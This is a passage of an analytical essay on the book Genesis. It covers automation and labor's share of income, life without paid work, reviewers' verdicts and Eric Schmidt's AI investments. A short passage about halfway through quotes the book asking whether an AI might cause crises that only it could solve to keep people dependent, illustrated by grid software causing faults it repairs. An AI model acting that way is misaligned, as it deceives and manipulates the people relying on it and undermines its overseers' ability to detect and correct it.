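If output doubles, workers lose only if their share falls by more than half. In the worst case, a tax of just under 7% on the owners' 150 units would bring workers back to 60. Letting workers' income double along with output would take about 47% of what the owners receive. So a promise that nobody will be worse off is a far smaller commitment than a promise that everyone will share equally in the growth.

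The example's fall to 25% is a harsh assumption. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share settles at about 40% if no new kinds of work replace those that are automated, and at about 60% if new work offsets the automation. Either outcome would leave the workers in the table better off.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and find that a falling labor share has usually been good for wages. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, there is a labor share at which wages are highest, and that it depends only on capital per worker. When the labor share is above that level, more automation lowers it and raises wages. They estimate that the labor share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and that its fall accounted for 16% of American real wage growth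 between 1954 and 2019.

A simple textbook model shows how this can happen and where it stops. If each worker has *k* units of capital and labor's share is *s*, output per worker is *k*^(1−*s*), and the wage is *s* times that amount. With *k* = 10 and a labor share of 60%, output per worker is about 2.5 and the wage is 1.51. At 43%, the wage is 1.60, close to its peak. At 25%, output per worker has risen to 5.6, but the wage has dropped to 1.41. Automation at first raises output per worker enough to increase wages even as labor's share falls. Past the peak, wages fall even though output keeps growing. More capital per worker would move the peak to a lower labor share.

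The invented example is therefore possible in theory, but Autor and Kausik's estimates suggest that rich countries are still on the side of the peak where automation helps wages. Their American wage data stop in 2019, so they can't show how far AI will go. In one family of models surveyed in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), labor's share can remain stable as AI automates more jobs, provided progress isn't too fast, and collapses only if machines can eventually do every job. *Genesis* takes superintelligence for granted, which is close to assuming that machines will reach that point, and this makes its abundance plausible but its problem of inclusion most severe.

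Direct evidence about AI is still thin. *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (Venturini, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) compared 238 regions in 21 European countries and found that labor's share of income tended to decline where inventors patented more AI, especially in industrial regions. This fits the book's concern about owners, though patents show where people invent AI rather than where employers use it, and a falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling pay. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reported in August that labor's position had worsened markedly since the pandemic, and quoted a JPMorgan economist who found that returns on capital were higher after the pandemic than before it. Any effect of AI is hard to separate from everything else that changed in those years.

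### Life without paid work

Even if everyone received a generous payment, people would still have to decide what to do all day. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt write, in a passage quoted by Losey, that they worry about "a great fraction of humans" becoming passive consumers of content made by AI. They insist that the loss of paid work does not concern them, and point out that some people can already have what they want without working. "We call them the rich and the retired," they write.

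*Genesis* treats the difficulty of adjusting to abundance as probably temporary. It concedes that some people will at first feel that machines have taken away their main source of fulfillment, and that this will be "a jarring experience". Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt think human instinct will in time lead people to keep striving, perhaps in new fields or as partners of AI. People may go on working "not for pay, but for pleasure and pride". Kirkus, which finds some of the book's solutions ingenious, describes a long section on such a life.

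The comparison with the rich and the retired suggests only that people can live well without a job when they have money and security. But most retired people can look back on a working life, and many chose when to stop. Mundie told Top Traders Unplugged that people looking for junior intellectual jobs were already finding it harder to get work. So the first people to live without paid work may be graduates in their twenties, who have no savings or career behind them.

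Mundie also takes the loss of work more seriously than the quoted passage suggests. He said human dignity had always depended so much on work, including raising children, that people would have to think of it differently. Kissinger worried about the speed of change. Mundie recalled that long before *Genesis*, Kissinger was saying that the printing press took 300 years to transform European society and that computers were changing things much faster than institutions could adjust. A transition that takes several generations to turn out well would still be bad for the people who live through it. Mundie complained that in the United States "there's no real planning for it".

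## What reviewers praised and criticised

Reviews of *Genesis* were positive in The Spectator, Business Standard and DigFin, mixed in Kirkus and the New York Journal of Books, and critical in Publishers Weekly and Library Journal.

In August 2024, three months before publication, a Publishers Weekly reviewer called *Genesis* "warmed-over" and thought it added nothing significant to the conversation on AI. Kirkus credited it with "astute if often oddball insights". The New York Journal of Books' reviewer thought the book's hyperbole was both a strength and a weakness, and that deference to Kissinger sometimes weakened its questioning. This reviewer twice calls *Genesis* *The Age of AI*, which is the title of the 2021 book.

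Even reviewers who admired "Genesis" disagreed about how optimistic it is. The Spectator's reviewer finished it with "a deep foreboding". Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt give humanity a decade at most to get things right, and the reviewer thought they did not seem optimistic. Balakrishnan, in Business Standard, took the book's message to be that people should meet AI with optimism.

Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his blog in December 2024 (Bayesian Investor's *Book review*) and found it frustrating. He still considered it "somewhat important" because it mentions Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers known for warning about AI, without criticizing them. He thought this would lead some political and military leaders to take the risks more seriously, given Kissinger's name on the cover.

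John Murray Press, the British publisher, and The Nile, an Australian bookseller, also advertise the book with extracts of praise from three major newspapers. The Wall Street Journal calls the book "wise and deeply sane", The Economist says Kissinger "is pointing in the right direction", and the Financial Times extract is the single word "Compelling". Readers can learn little about the full reviews from these extracts. The Spectator's extract, "An impassioned warning and an urgent challenge", is accurate but omits the reviewer's doubts about whether the book's main proposals could work.

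### Few words on science and prosperity

"Prosperity" and "Science" take up more than a fifth of the main text, but most reviewers pass over them quickly.

| Review | Verdict | What it covers of the two hopeful chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers Weekly | Critical | A sentence on substitutes for oil and gas and on longer lives |
| Library Journal | Critical | Nothing specific |
| McCluskey | Mostly critical | Nothing specific |
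| Kirkus | Mixed | Two sentences, on abundance and on a life of leisure |
| New York Journal of Books | Mixed | Brief mentions of abundance, alien life and unexplained results |
| DigFin | Favorable | A quoted passage on wealth and poverty, and a paragraph on deferring to machines |
| Business Standard | Favorable | Nothing specific |
| Coleman | Favorable | Nothing specific |
| The Spectator | Favorable | A short paragraph on AI's benefits in general |

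Losey's review is the exception, with its long extracts from "Prosperity".

Two reviewers attribute the hope of abundance to people other than Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt. The Spectator's reviewer writes of "enthusiastic techno-optimists" who think AI may help with climate change and poverty. According to Kirkus, the authors believe that AI's builders assume it will bring a golden age. But Losey quotes the authors stating a cautious version of this hope as their own.

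None of the reviewers in the table examines how cheaper intelligence would lead to cheaper goods, or what would limit the speed of discovery. Their complaints about abstraction mostly concern the book as a whole, and they praise it without endorsing its economics.

### Missing evidence, vague advice and dated descriptions

Reviewers most often criticise *Genesis* for being too abstract. They mean different things by this, and some of their criticisms are better founded than others.

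Publishers Weekly's reviewer found "precious little in the way of evidence" in *Genesis*. The reviewer's example was the claim that machines could one day become sentient, which the reviewer thought rested only on faith in technological progress. Smith quotes what may be the same passage, where *Genesis* says "we should expect" AIs to reach conclusions about history, the universe and themselves, and to develop "a rudimentary self‑consciousness in the process". This is a forecast, and a machine could reach conclusions about history without being conscious.

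Library Journal's reviewer makes a similar complaint about the first part of the book, which presents AI as an unstoppable force that most people will soon be unable to understand. The reviewer found no persuasive or scientific argument for this view. AI has since advanced very quickly, so the forecast may well have been right, but readers in 2024 still needed reasons to believe it.

Publishers Weekly's reviewer complains that the book neglects AI's well-documented limitations. This may be too harsh, since the New York Journal of Books' reviewer notes that the authors call today's AIs "deeply flawed".

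*Genesis* recommends developing AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions", which Publishers Weekly's reviewer calls "a vague cop-out". The criticism is fair, because the advice rules out very little. A government that banned AI surveillance and one that used it to watch every citizen could both say they were following their moral convictions.

Some of the other advice in "Genesis" is more definite, and a legislator could at least start drafting a rule from it. The Spectator's reviewer describes a proposal for an international licensing body. Balakrishnan reports that the book also calls for regulators to make sure that training data is inclusive and that the public can scrutinize training methods. He also quotes its advice that scientists "find technical measures for instilling intrinsic safeguards in every AI system", but this doesn't explain how to do so.

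McCluskey gives the most examples of unclear or dated accounts of AI in *Genesis*. The book says that "a security dilemma of existential nature" awaits in the years, months, weeks and days before the first superintelligence, which makes him suspect that Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt expect its arrival to be clear enough to date to a particular day. He also complains that the book gives little sense of which dangers matter most. He could hardly tell whether they thought human extinction worse than the end of democracy.

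McCluskey considers the descriptions of current AI the weakest part of the book. *Genesis* predicts a phase in which machine intelligence may feel "eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals". He thinks this was plausible for the best systems of 2021 or 2022, but that by late 2024 the best systems were more like human children. He suggests that the long delay between Kissinger's writing and publication caused some of the problem.

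McCluskey is less convincing about "groundedness", the book's term for a reliable relationship between a machine's representations and reality. He says that since 2022 the field had increasingly treated this as a solved problem. But chatbots were still inventing facts and references in 2024, so *Genesis* was justified in calling it a current concern.

The book's comparison of machines with brains is also unclear. Kirkus and Smith both uncritically repeat the claim that the average AI supercomputer is 120 million times faster than the human brain. The figure probably compares the switching speeds of computer chips and nerve cells. Home computers in the 1990s also switched far faster than nerve cells, but nobody considered them more intelligent than people.

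DigFin's reviewer concedes that the book's questions "begin and end in the abstract" but thinks the speculation is useful. The reviewer argues that business books should normally be practical, but AI is changing so fast that today's hypothetical questions may soon be practical ones for executives, regulators and investors.

DigFin's reviewer quotes a passage in which "Genesis" asks whether an AI might cause crises that only it could solve, to keep people dependent on it. The question is useful even without evidence that this will happen. For example, a power company could ask how its engineers would notice if the software running the grid were causing the faults it repaired.

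The defense doesn't work for predictions, such as the one about self-consciousness, because readers need a reason to believe them. It also doesn't excuse vague advice, since a government preparing for something uncertain still has to decide what to do. And it makes errors about current AI more serious, because people who misjudge what machines can do today will prepare for the wrong future.

### Schmidt's stake in AI

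Another complaint is that people who profit from AI wrote the book. This could be a conflict of interest, because they could gain financially if readers or governments accepted their views.

A critic who mentions an author's financial stake may be claiming that the stake exists, that it shaped the text, or that the argument is therefore wrong. Financial records can establish the stake. Showing that it shaped the text would require evidence from the writing or from how the book came about. Neither finding would show that the argument is wrong, because that depends on facts about AI.

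Schmidt had a financial stake in Alphabet, Google's parent company. PortfolioSavvy's *Eric E. Schmidt*, a summary of a filing with American regulators, lists 56.9 million Class A shares on December 31, 2024, six weeks after the book was published. The shares were worth more than $10 billion.

Schmidt also invested in Anthropic more than three years before the book came out. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* lists him among the backers of the company's first large funding round, in 2021. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said he had invested tens of millions of dollars and owned around 1% of the company. Schmidt declined to comment, and it was unclear whether he had sold any shares.

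*Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in October that the stake could be worth as much as $20 billion if Anthropic went public at its target of $2 trillion. But *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the company’s value at around $1.1 trillion the day after its shares began trading in November, so a 1% stake would have been worth about $11 billion.

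That sum would be misleading as a figure for 2024. In March 2025, four months after the book's publication, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, which would have made 1% of the company worth about $615 million. While the book was being written, Schmidt had far more money in Alphabet than in Anthropic.

Schmidt also had several smaller AI investments. The deals database MergerLinks lists him as an investor in SandboxAQ and Mistral AI in 2023 and in H Company and Magic in 2024, all before the book's publication. It also lists NewLimit, a biotechnology company whose work on aging relates to the hope in "Genesis" that AI might extend lifespans. In November 2023, Fortune reported that he would put an undisclosed sum into kyutai, a French laboratory for open-source AI research. The Straits Times also lists Reflection AI and World Labs among his investments, without giving dates.

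Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the Pentagon until 2021, and a 2024 TIME profile called him one of the most influential voices on AI policy in Washington. Critics had already accused him of mixing public and private roles. Quartz described emails, obtained by the Tech Transparency Project, in which an employee of his private venture fund asked the commission's staff whom Schmidt should meet in China "in a personal capacity". He later met leaders of China's AI industry. The emails suggest that he used public staff for a private trip, but don't show that he profited from it.

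The Nile's author biography for the British paperback calls Schmidt a "technologist, entrepreneur, and philanthropist" and names two of his nonprofits but none of his investments. But the publisher's biography of Mundie says that he invests in young AI companies.

The Nile's page for "Genesis" quotes ten people who endorsed the book, five of whom have run or held senior posts at Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praises its look at "a future of almost limitless possibility", though he also mentions complex new challenges. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls it "an essential read". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says the best answer to the book's questions is to put "intelligent tools and technologies in the hands of people". Microsoft sells such tools. Publishers usually ask for endorsements like these, so they are better evidence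 of the authors' connections than of the book's quality.

### Whittaker and Suchman on the earlier book

The most detailed argument that Schmidt's interests shaped his writing is a 2021 review of *The Age of AI* in The American Prospect by Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology. They considered the book's intellectual contribution marginal but its political purpose important.

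Whittaker and Suchman read the book as a companion to the work of Schmidt's commission, which had recommended $40 billion in federal investment in AI and warned that China might overtake the United States. In their view, the book and the commission's report both treated the computing power of large technology companies as critical national infrastructure and proposed solutions that would enrich those companies. They also thought the book made the companies seem too important to regulate or break up, and noted that most of the AI systems it used as examples came from Google, Google's parent company or firms that those two had bought.

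Whittaker and Suchman mainly criticised the idea that AI is inevitable. *The Age of AI* said that AI could not be "uninvented" and that attempts to halt it would let bolder people shape the future. The two critics replied that the public could choose whether to develop and adopt AI, and that this choice threatened companies whose growth depended on the spread of AI.

Two reviewers criticised *Genesis* for treating advanced AI as inevitable, and the criticism is mostly fair. DigFin's reviewer says the book takes the arrival of superintelligence as a given, and the New York Journal of Books' reviewer found "a sense of breathless inevitability". *Genesis* does say that having no artificial general intelligence would be better than having a misaligned one, but Mundie considers a worldwide halt unachievable.

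The complaint about regulation applies less well to *Genesis*, which proposes licensing AI production facilities, though a skeptic could answer that large companies can afford licenses more easily than small rivals. The complaint about rivalry with China also needs changing, since the new book proposes that the United States and China manage the dangers together.

Whittaker and Suchman also faulted *The Age of AI* for saying little about labor and nothing about climate change. *Genesis* discusses life without paid work at length, and its publisher presents climate change as a crisis that AI will help address. It is unclear from the reviews whether *Genesis* accounts for the energy that AI consumes.

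The charge of favoring Google is harder to apply to *Genesis*, because no reviewer has made a similar count of its examples. AlphaFold, the best-known case of AI in science, comes from a company owned by Alphabet, but its creators won a Nobel Prize for it, and an author with no Alphabet shares would probably have chosen it too.

Whittaker and Suchman's view of the technology has aged badly. They called AI brittle and said the book's grand portrait looked nothing like the systems companies were developing. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since become far more capable. Their argument about who profits doesn't depend on AI being weak, and it matters more if AI is powerful.

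### Whether the stake shaped *Genesis*

Smith comes closest to making the charge against *Genesis* itself, writing that the authors' optimism "may be colored by their interests". He doesn't name any investments or develop the point, though he later quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari as saying that technology entrepreneurs tend to praise their own creations. Smith also discloses that Ferguson and the publisher arranged his advance copy.

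DigFin's reviewer writes that "Genesis", whose authors include former Google and Microsoft executives, doesn't address whether the vast spending on generative AI will pay off. The reviewer says it also ignores low-quality AI content, the taking of other people's intellectual property and the decline of Google's search results. A financial interest could explain these omissions, but so could the authors' preference for very large questions.

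Schmidt's stake may have affected the book in a less obvious way, through Kissinger. Schmidt introduced him to Hassabis and Amodei, and owned shares in both men's companies, in Hassabis's case through Alphabet. By Schmidt's account, an Anthropic model won Kissinger over. Kissinger, the author with the least connection to the industry, therefore learned about AI partly from people whose success would make his co-author richer. McCluskey recommends the book to readers who trust Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of people connected with technology companies, but Kissinger's forecasts were not entirely independent of such people.

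The book warns about the power of AI companies, which counts against the charge that it was written only to promote the industry. But the warning poses little risk to Schmidt unless it leads to action. Higher taxes on AI companies' profits could lower the value of his shares, and the book leaves that idea undeveloped. The authors' general habit of abstraction is a simpler explanation for this than Schmidt's financial interest, because they are just as vague about extinction and machine consciousness, where no such motive is apparent.

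Balakrishnan replies instead that anything "this experienced trio" writes must be wise and "not the usual tech hype". DigFin's reviewer similarly trusts such prominent authors to be careful. The three men's careers are good evidence that they know how governments and technology companies work, but not that they are impartial, because Schmidt's years at Google gave him both his expertise and much of his fortune.

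Schmidt's financial stake matters more for claims that readers can't check. Any well-equipped laboratory can test AlphaFold's predictions, and their accuracy doesn't depend on who owns Alphabet's shares. There is no similar test for the forecast that superintelligence will arrive and could make most people rich. Where *Genesis* gives little evidence for that forecast, readers have to rely on the judgment of Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, and Schmidt's investments are a good reason to seek a second opinion.
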